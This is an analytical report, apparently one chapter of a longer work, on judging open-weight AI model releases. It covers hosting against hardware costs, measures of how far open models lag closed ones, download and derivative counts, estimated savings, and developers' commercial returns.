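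Users who don't need the abilities of Muse Spark Open can have a smaller private model for less than a sixth of the price of the pair. Apple ran Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model with 27 billion weights, at its native precision in at most 68 GB of memory. That fits in the 96 GB version of the same computer, which costs about $6,800.

The alternative is to pay a hosting company for each token. On the day after the release, *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, so customers could not save money by switching between them. The identical prices might reflect close competition or a cost that all five shared, and one day's figures can't show which. The five may not have been selling the same thing, since two stated that they ran a 4-bit version and the other three did not state their precision.

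Consider a school where 500 pupils each ask ten questions a day. Suppose that a question, with its accompanying material, comes to 1,000 tokens, and that the model produces 2,000 tokens in reply, including its reasoning. The daily cost is then:

- 5 million tokens sent, at $1.25 per million: $6.25
- 10 million tokens produced, at $4.25 per million: $42.50

The total is $48.75 a day, or about $9,260 for a school year of 190 days. The two Mac Studios would cost as much as nearly five years of hosting, before electricity and maintenance, and they might be too slow. Apple measured a little over 36 tokens per second on four linked machines. At that speed, a system that handled one question at a time would need about 77 hours to answer one day's questions. Handling several at once could be faster, but a school would have to test whether it was fast enough.

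Renting is clearly cheaper for this school, and probably for most small organisations. But the school has to send its pupils' questions to an outside company, so it needs a contract that controls what the company may do with them. An organisation that has very sensitive records, or that would keep its own machines busy day and night, may have good reason to buy them.

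## Measuring how far the open model lags

A school that can afford to run an open model still needs to know how good the model is. Assessors usually compare it with closed models and report how many days or months it lags behind. Published estimates for Kimi K3 range from about one month to six because analysts use different tests and match models in different ways.

### Counting the days

To compute a lag, take the open model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the rule as

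gap = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached its score.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) applied this rule to the leading open-weight models on 3 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest of the open-weight models, and Amazon's Ergo scored highest of the American ones.

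| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 337 | 323 |
| **First closed model to reach it** | Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September | Claude Fable 5, on 9 June |
| **Weights published** | 4 November | 1 December |
| **Lag at release** | 64 days | 175 days |
| **Distance on 3 December** | 93 days | 177 days |

The lag in the last row grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Developers tend to quote the lag at release, when it is smallest, so an assessor should note the date of any figure. Raschka's release-day lags show no steady decline. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026.

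Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averages the lag over every day, not just release days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in its earlier study of 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch's matching rule favors open models. To account for uncertainty in its scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results and treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

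Both analysts need a scale that stays the same over time, because developers stop using a test once most models do well on it. Raschka used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an estimate based on item response theory. Examiners developed this method to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar framework to put models and tests on one scale, even when the models took different tests.

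CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results, then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks at the difficulty where DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half.

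### From months to ability

A user can't tell from a lag in months how much more the closed model can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts the lag into a difference in task length, using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long tasks. METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

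Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The closed model's horizon is therefore longer by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Mozilla puts the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. An open model 4.4 months behind would have a horizon of about 6.9 hours, which is 5.1 hours shorter. If the lag stays the same and horizons keep doubling every 5.5 months, then after one doubling they will be 24 and 13.8 hours, or 10.2 hours apart. A constant lag in months therefore leaves a growing amount of work that only the closed model can do.

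If progress speeds up while the lag stays the same, even the ratio grows. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months would give a ratio of about 2.3 instead of 1.74. A steady lag is therefore weak evidence that the public is keeping up.

Mozilla also estimates that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and there is little data on the longest tasks. METR (2026) reports that only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a human eight hours or more.

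Lag also doesn't depend on how far ahead the best closed model is. On 3 December the top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. If it had scored 500, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind, because the calculation uses only the date when a closed model first reached 337. An assessor should report the difference in scores as well as the lag.

People waiting for an open model as good as today's best closed one need a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimated in July that Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index. It extended the trend to forecast that Chinese models would take eleven months to match Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model with restricted access. That forecast may prove too pessimistic, because Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index in November, and the article had rated Fable 5 almost as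 highly as Mythos Preview. However, the two indices measure somewhat different things.

### Which models to compare

The figures so far compare the best open model with the best closed model the public can use. This is the right comparison for someone choosing a model, but a poor measure of any one company's policy. If Anthropic releases a stronger model, Muse Spark Open falls further behind the public frontier even if Meta's policy hasn't changed.

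To learn how much a company is holding back, an assessor has to compare its open model with its closed ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch scored at 140.8, on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's closed o3-mini, which scored 141.6, had been available since 31 January, so the open model was at least 186 days behind OpenAI's own technology. On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, about nine points above the open model. The margins of error on all three scores are several points wide.

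Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the public frontier when Moonshot released its weights. Moonshot was already selling the same system, so the open model lagged the company's own product only by the delay in releasing the weights, which was planned to be no more than 11 days.

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after only about two months as a closed service, so its gap looks small. That figure leaves out Wonder, a stronger model that Meta has not promised to publish.

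The delay between a company announcing a model and publishing its weights is easier to check than the model's score. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, reports that Chinese developers usually publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American ones often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. Meta released some early Llama models on the day it announced them, released Llama 3.1 after 96 days, and never published the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth. RedMonk thinks commercial motives now explain such delays better than safety reviews do.

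A released model, open or closed, may also be well behind models that companies have trained but not released. Raschka and Epoch warn that their figures leave out unreleased models. The delay between the end of training and release can be long. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was 218 days for OpenAI's GPT-4.

### What distorts the figures

Developers can make a model look closer to the frontier by training it on tasks that resemble well-known tests. CAISI found signs of this when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about level with closed models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, some of which were private, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

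The gap was concentrated in a few areas. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the best American models on high-school competition mathematics, where all of them scored above 90%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI is part of the US government, which sees Chinese AI companies as rivals, but it committed to its set of tests in advance. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the gap.

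Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fits the same pattern. Z.ai rated the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives it 42% on PortBench, well below even the older Opus 4.6. These results are a good reason to wait for independent tests of Muse Spark Open, since the scores published with that model came from Meta.

Averages cause a different problem, because a model can do well overall and badly on the one task a user cares about. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in July. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model never managed to run arbitrary code in 41 attack tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

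The UK's AI Security Institute has also measured the lag on cyberattacks separately, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for cyberattacks and for a visual test in which models work out how to assemble furniture from photographs. Together with the two general estimates for Kimi K3, they give the following range:

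| Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch's general index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch's furniture test | Leading open models | About 7 months |

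The first two rows differ by about three months for the same model because the indices give weight to different abilities. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calculated that 58% of the Intelligence Index consisted of short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, two areas where open models are strong. The paper's author considers that index a guide to everyday usefulness and Epoch's a better measure of general ability. Fitting smooth trend lines to Epoch's index, instead of comparing individual models, raised the estimated lag to about six months.

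Indices also change. Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its Intelligence Index as models master them, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives equal weight to coding, science, knowledge work and general ability. The same model can therefore rise or fall relative to others when the index is revised. Raschka avoided the index for this reason.

The choice of index can greatly affect the estimated lag. In mid-2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. When Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate measures, their average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while most other lags had grown moderately. On 3 December itself, the best open model was 93 days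 behind on Raschka's Progress Index.

The choice of unit can also mislead readers. In July 2026 Mozilla announced that the performance gap had narrowed to "just 3%" and that open models were no longer playing catch-up. Its September report put the gap at three points on the Intelligence Index, but also included the 4.4-month lag and the 1.74-fold difference in task length. A reader who saw only the 3% figure would probably think the models were nearly interchangeable.

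### When a model is good enough

Many users have little reason to care about a model's rank. RedMonk argues that AI models became far more useful in November 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models that could reliably handle long coding tasks. On this view, the important date is when open models reached that level, which RedMonk puts at July 2026, with Kimi K3, or April by a looser standard. Closed models have improved since, but RedMonk thinks the difference is unimportant for many tasks.

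Mozilla makes a similar case with task lengths. It says that open and closed models can both do tasks of under eight hours and neither can do tasks of over twelve, so the choice matters only in between. These cutoffs are too sharp, because a model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and at its time horizon it still fails half the time. An office that needs the work to be right nine times out of ten would reach both models' limits at much shorter tasks, so the range where the closed model is worth paying for could include more everyday work.

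Mozilla's survey gives the argument better support. Of 1,411 developers, only 17% named inadequate performance as a challenge in using open models, while 27% named infrastructure costs. The survey may understate the problem, since people who need the best model may never have tried an open one.

*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) puts the lag at a steady six months or so and argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. By the time an open model can do last year's most valuable work, customers are paying for something else. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) gives law, accounting and healthcare as the next examples, where good training data is more private than it is for computer code. Closed laboratories also have a strong financial reason to stay ahead, because their customers would switch to cheaper open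 models if the two became equivalent.

Mozilla's comparison of Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 partly supports this. Kimi K3 ranked first on a test of building websites, but Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work. By the standard Elo formula, a judge comparing the two models' work would prefer Fable 5's about 63% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but a customer could reasonably accept the weaker model for a large enough discount.

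Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found evidence for both sides. They divided the history of language models into three periods and measured how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. The time roughly halved from one period to the next, reaching 4.8 months when Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5. But three periods are a small sample for establishing a trend, and closed laboratories had already released stronger models by the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests the team had chosen, but the team still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it.

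The "good enough" argument is strongest for tasks with a fixed standard. A model that explains fractions well enough for a school will still do so after a better one appears. The argument is much weaker where people compete. A company defending its network needs to keep up with its attackers, and a law firm may lose clients to a rival with a better model. In such work, access to the frontier can matter a great deal even when the open model is excellent by last year's standards.

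An assessor can list the tasks that the release is supposed to help with, set a pass mark for each before looking at any scores, and then test the version of the open model that users can afford to run. The model's rank hardly matters for tasks it passes, but if it fails a task that a closed model passes, the lag roughly indicates how long users may have to wait for an open model that can do it.

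## Estimating what developers and users gain

A model that passes all of a user's tests can still add nothing if the user already had one that did. Supporters often cite the number of downloads and derivative models, which are easy to count but don't show what users could already do before the release.

### What people build with open weights

Because fine-tuning is cheap, one release can help people the developer has never heard of, in languages and trades it would never have served.

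Competition between hosts also lowers prices. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Open models there cost about 84% less than closed ones, weighted by use. According to MIT Sloan, Nagle compares the hosts to Red Hat, which sells support for the free Linux operating system. The customer gets the benefits of free software, and the vendor is responsible for keeping it running and secure. People who use only closed models can also gain if the owners of those models cut prices to keep them.

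Some organisations adopt open models for control as well as price, as the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes. Hugging Face used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, an open model, to analyse the July 2026 attack on its systems, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The gain is unusually clear here because closed models had refused the task.

In Mozilla's report, the company's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, gives two examples from places where companies see little profit. In the far north of New Zealand, a broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Krikorian writes that none of these users "could have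 rented this".

The cassava model can give a diagnosis to a farmer without an internet connection, which an online service can't. To value this, an assessor would also need to know how often the diagnosis is right and whether farmers lose fewer plants as a result. Both examples are small, specialised models, so they are better evidence for open AI in general than for the release of a large language model like Muse Spark Open.

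Companies also build commercial models from large open ones. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese model. This let Cursor offer its own model without paying to train one from scratch.

Researchers can repeat an experiment on an open model years later, because nobody can change or withdraw their copy. In *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, Reynolds (2026) looked at the latest papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the leading machine-learning conferences. Papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones three to one, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news story about the findings. This shows that AI researchers rely heavily on open weights, although many of them study the models themselves, and researchers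 in other sciences may rely on open weights less.

### Counting downloads and derivatives

Hugging Face published the most widely quoted adoption figures in August 2026. In a passage quoted by Constellation Research, it counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on its site, 4.7 times the number of Llama repositories (pages that hold a model's files). Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. Qwen gained roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day from January to July and had more than 170,000 by the end of November, 凤凰网 reports.

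According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of the site's 2.96 million model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Models with under a billion weights accounted for 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3 and most other models that people compare with the frontier are in the over-100-billion group, so total downloads provide almost no information about them.

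No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. One popular model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that software can search by meaning. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about seven million a day, but only 5,156 people had marked it as a favourite, so most of the downloads must have come from machines.

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tried to produce cleaner download figures. They tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, excluding other types such as search models and image generators, and removed abnormal spikes from the older data. Even so, models with fewer than 10 billion weights made up about three quarters of the downloads.

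Lambert and Brand counted derivatives using the tag where uploaders name the original model. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only changed the file format. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%.

Alibaba's own claims are much larger. Rai (2026) reported them in August in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, and TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compared them with Hugging Face's count.

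| | Alibaba | Hugging Face | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen downloads** | More than 3 billion in six months | 2,045 million in 2026, up to August | 942 million from late 2023 to March 2026 |
| **Qwen derivatives** | More than 300,000 | 151,448 | 69% of new ones in February 2026 |

Part of the difference may come from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site for distributing models, which Hugging Face can't track. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, explains that the rest depends on which models people count and how they clean the data. All three counts put Qwen far ahead, so they are good enough for ranking model families, but they are much less useful for estimating how much anyone gained.

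Download counts can misstate how much a model is used, because a download is only a request for a file. Suppose a software company runs an automatic test 50 times a day, and each run downloads a small model again. That adds 18,250 downloads a year, even if nobody reads the model's answers. A hospital that downloads a model once and lets 2,000 staff use it adds only one. AI World notes that some people also download a model repeatedly to raise its count.

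The number of derivatives is also a flawed measure of what developers and users gain. Volunteers and companies had published 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and Qwen's own team had made only 54 of them. If Hugging Face counted all of these as derivatives, they made up about 19% of its total. A conversion is useful to someone with a laptop, but more conversions of the same model don't give it new abilities. Many derivatives are also experiments that their makers abandoned. About 86% of all models on the site have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and they stay in the count for as long as they stay online.

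Lambert and Brand suggest a fairer way to compare large models, which they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM = the model's downloads after t days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size after t days

A score above 1 means the model is ahead of that tenth-ranked model at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, so interest in it lasted. MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model, started at 4.2 and fell to 0.8 within 90 days. The measure keeps small models' downloads from obscuring those of large ones, and it shows whether people kept downloading a model after the publicity ended. It can't distinguish a hospital's download from one made by an automated test.

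Records of actual use are a better measure than download counts. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025, and by January it was handling 27% of the text that OpenRouter's leading open models processed. Downloads didn't rise to match, because customers were using copies that hosts had already downloaded.

### What open models save

Nagle and Yue used published benchmark scores and OpenRouter's records to estimate savings in dollars. From May to September 2025, closed models handled 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and brought in more than 95% of the revenue. On average, they cost about six times as much as open models and scored only about 10% higher on benchmarks.

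Some OpenRouter customers used a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. By one estimate, switching would have saved them between $104 million and $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of the platform's revenue.

OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, so Nagle and Yue had to scale up the savings estimated there to the whole market. Their preferred estimate is a saving of a little over 70% of a $35.1 billion market, or $24.8 billion a year. Other assumptions about the size of the market and the share saved give estimates from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

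The $24.8 billion is money that customers could have saved but did not, rather than value that open models already provide. To estimate that existing value, Nagle and Yue reversed the exercise and calculated how much more the users of open models would have paid for closed ones. The extra cost was $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, so the realised gain was at most about a twentieth of the possible one.

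The larger figure depends on the strong assumption that only price and benchmark scores matter to customers. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have other good reasons to stay, such as the cost of switching, trust in a brand or reluctance to use a foreign model. If a firm would have to spend $50,000 rewriting and retesting its software to save $30,000 a year, it is sensible to stay for the first year. Benchmarks can also overstate how capable open models are, as the government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed, so an open model with a higher score may not be better at the customer's work.

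Scaling up from 1% of the market adds more uncertainty. OpenRouter makes it easy to change models, so its customers may care more about price than a bank with a long contract does. The estimate also uses 2025 prices, although closed-model companies would surely have cut theirs if most of their customers had started to leave. Nagle works with the Linux Foundation, which signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, but the study states its assumptions, and its low estimate of realised value hardly helps that cause.

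Other omissions make the estimate of the realised gain too low. Nagle and Yue left out fine-tuned models, models that people run on their own hardware, and what researchers learn from open weights. Those are most of the benefits that supporters of derivatives have in mind. The Māori speech models and the cassava diagnosis would add nothing to the total, because nobody buys them through OpenRouter.

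Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 26.8% to 71.7% in a year, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (November 2026). *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, gives a similar share, 69.1%. Open models now cost about a quarter as much as closed ones on average, so the discount has shrunk a little. Customers have evidently started to get some of the savings that Nagle and Yue thought they were missing.

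OpenRouter's data probably overstates the shift to open models in the wider market. On Vercel, a platform for building and hosting web applications, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to the Chinese journalist 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Converting a share of tokens into dollars also requires knowing which model each customer would have used instead.

Lower prices don't always reduce bills. Gradient Flow's *Open Models Will Absorb Most of the AI Spend* warns that companies often respond to cheap tokens by using far more of them. Suppose a firm runs 100 tasks at $1 each, the price falls to 25 cents, and it now runs 500. Its bill rises from $100 to $125. The firm is still better off, because it saves $75 on the original tasks and considers the other 400 worth 25 cents each, but an assessor who looked only at the bill would record a loss.

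### When the cheaper model costs more

A price per token or per task leaves out the cost of failures. For example, Amazon's Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

Set the cost of one attempt by Opus 5.5 at 1, so that an attempt by Ergo costs 0.1. Let h be the cost of having a person repair a failure, in the same units. Ergo fails 35% of the time and Opus 5.5 fails 15% of the time, so the average cost of a finished task is:

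- Ergo: 0.1 + 0.35h
- Opus 5.5: 1 + 0.15h

The two are equal when 0.9 = 0.2h, or h = 4.5. Ergo is cheaper only if a repair costs less than 4.5 times as much as an attempt by Opus 5.5. If that attempt costs $2, the limit is $9, or nine minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. Many repairs take longer than that, which can cancel out a tenfold difference in price.

Customers can also try Ergo first and give Opus 5.5 only the tasks that Ergo fails. Every task then costs 0.1, and 35% of them cost a further 1. A person has to repair only the tasks that both models fail, which can't be more than 15% of the total. The average cost is therefore at most 0.45 + 0.15h, which is 0.55 less than sending everything to Opus 5.5, whatever the value of h.

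| Cost of a repair (h) | Ergo only | Opus 5.5 only | Ergo first, then Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| 4.5 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 2.50 | 1.95 |

Once a repair costs more than 1.75, the combination also costs less than Ergo alone. So a weaker open model can save money even for people who need a stronger closed one. 龙 reports that analysts at the bank UBS see this kind of routing as a central way for companies to control their AI spending.

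The calculation assumes that someone notices each failure. Programmers can often catch failures with automatic tests, but a lawyer may not discover a wrong clause until a client loses a case over it. The pass rates also come from a test that Amazon chose, so a customer should replace them with results from its own work.

The same calculation gives a very different result on other tests. GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the software tasks in DeepSWE at an average cost of $3.99, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41, according to 凤凰网. The open model saves $9.42 per attempt and fails one more task in a hundred, so it is cheaper unless fixing a failed task costs more than $942. Because the scores are rounded, the true difference could be nearly two points, which would lower that threshold to about $470.

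Closed models have the advantage in scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most of the other open models scored below 10%. Even if DeepSeek's model were free, it would be cheaper only when repairing a failed attempt cost less than twice as much as an attempt by GPT-6 Astra. Few scientists could finish a failed analysis that cheaply. A single figure for what open models save would hide this difference between software and science.

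### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

So far the comparison has been between an open model and a closed one. To credit a particular company with the gain, an assessor has to compare its release with the best option that users would have had if that company had released nothing:

gain from the release = cost with the best remaining option − cost with the release

Customers who use Ergo alone and pay 1 for each repair spend 0.45 per finished task, which is 0.70 less than the 1.15 they would spend with Opus 5.5. But some of them could have used another open model. Suppose one passes the same 65% of tasks and costs 0.15 per attempt, and that some customers already have another that is as cheap and as good as Ergo.

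| Best option without Ergo | Cost of a finished task | Gain from Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| A slightly dearer open model | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| An equally good and cheap open model | 0.45 | 0 |

If 10% of customers are in the first position, 40% in the second and 50% in the third, the average gain is 0.07 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.09, or about 13% of the 0.70 suggested by a simple comparison with Opus 5.5. The shares are invented, but they show that a small group of customers with no good substitute can account for most of the gain.

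The customers for a model released behind the frontier might include people whose employers don't allow Chinese models. For them, a strong American model may replace an expensive closed one. Others need a particular size of model or a licence that their lawyers will accept. The lasting popularity of gpt-oss-120b suggests that many users want something that benchmark rankings don't measure. An assessor should ask such users what they did before the release and what they would do if the model disappeared.

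Llama's history gives some evidence of how replaceable one company's models are. In January 2025, Meta's models handled 37.4% of the open-model tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data. By August their share was zero, and Chinese models had replaced them. Some people were surely still using Llama, since the data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, but most customers found alternatives within months.

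OpenRouter's customers left Llama because better models had arrived, which is different from Meta withdrawing its models when nothing better was available. Developers were slower to leave. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives on Hugging Face despite few new releases, perhaps because people had already built tools and skills around it.

Nagle and Yue's estimate of realised value puts users' direct savings from all open models in 2025 at no more than $1.23 billion, which gives a rough limit on any one company's contribution. A company whose models handled a tenth of open use could have accounted for up to $123 million of those savings if its users would otherwise have moved to closed models. If other open models could have provided 90% of that amount, the company's own contribution falls to about $12 million. These figures leave out fine-tuning and research because the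 study measured only direct savings.

Subtracting the value of the remaining option can also give a company too little credit, because that option may exist only because of the release. If a rival built its model on Llama, or published it because Meta had published first, an assessor who imagines a world without Llama has to remove the rival's model too. A company that publishes six months before anyone else also gives users six months of savings, even if a rival later makes its model unnecessary.

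The gains from each open model also don't add up to the total gain from all of them. With twenty equally good open models, users would lose nothing if any one had never appeared, but they would have to pay for closed models if none had. A government considering a ban on open weights should look at the total, while someone judging Meta's or Amazon's claim to have helped the public should look at what that company added.

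The two answers can differ greatly even for a single event. If no company had published a capable model, Hugging Face's staff might have had to analyse the attack by hand. If Z.ai alone had published nothing, they could have tried a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

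## Tracing what the company gets in return

Meta cannot charge for copies of Muse Spark Open, so any return has to come from elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, says Meta's case for its earlier Llama models was at least as commercial as it was safety-driven. Assessors who know what a company gets in return can check whether users give the company anything in exchange for a free model, and judge how long it is likely to keep publishing.

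### What a free model can earn

The simplest return comes from selling the computing power that runs the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) gives the example of Alibaba, which publishes Qwen3-32B under the Apache 2.0 licence and charges customers to run it on Alibaba's cloud. IBM does much the same with its Granite models. Nvidia has committed $26 billion to open-weight models, according to the investor Gee (2026) in *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*. Gee reasons that any profit closed laboratories keep is money not spent on chips. Meta gets less from selling computing power than Alibaba does, because customers can rent the machines for Muse Spark Open from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

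Gee argues that Meta releases Llama to make a complement cheaper. Complements are products that people use together, such as processors and motherboards. In 1995 Intel sold about 85% of processors, so cutting their price would have cost it money on nearly every computer sold. Instead it took about 15% of the motherboard market and charged low prices that other makers had to match. Computers became cheaper and Intel sold more processors. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and cheap AI models help it build the services that carry the ads. Intel's example shows that the strategy can work, but not that Llama increased Meta's profits.

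A free model can also attract customers for a paid one. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) points out that companies that release only lightweight or older models often sell a platform with optimisation and computing power that small firms can't reproduce. A firm that outgrows Muse Spark Open might buy access to Wonder. To measure this return, an assessor would need to know how many paying customers started with the free model.

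Outsiders also improve published models at no cost to the developer. For example, they have converted Qwen models to run on ordinary computers. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, count such work as a saving for the developer. They also include a gain in reputation, which might help a company recruit engineers who already know its models. But they assume a value for that gain rather than measuring it, so there is little evidence on recruitment.

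Companies may also hope for political goodwill. On 10 August 2026, the day Meta published Muse Glimmer, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models (Reuters, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). He wanted fewer restrictions on training data, according to the Chinese journalist 鲍 in *Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战*. Chan's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reports that he also defended distillation, which the Trump administration had promised to crack down on when Chinese companies use it on American models. This is good evidence of what Meta wanted from the government, but it doesn't show that publishing a model helped Meta get it. 鲍 adds that Meta needed to reassure investors about spending of up to $145 billion that year. Meta's shares rose by as much as 2.6% on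 10 August, though one day's rise can have many causes.

Open models put pressure on rivals by giving the rivals' customers an alternative. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that use of both open and closed models grew after R1's release, and that American laboratories published their own open-weight models. Since use of closed models still grew, the pressure probably affected closed laboratories' prices and release decisions more than their total sales.

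Finally, a company that is short of chips, as Moonshot was, can rely on other firms' computing power to run its model. Scientific American pointed out that Moonshot could still sell subscriptions and its own API after other hosts began to offer Kimi K3. However, those hosts keep what their customers pay.

### A model of fees and openness

Some of these returns leave users free to go elsewhere, while others depend on keeping them. Xu and colleagues study how a company that wants to keep a customer chooses its price and its openness together. Their model has three businesses:

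- a developer, which already sells access to an AI model;
- a deployer, which adapts that model for an application such as a customer-service assistant;
- an entrant, which offers a rival model in the second of two periods.

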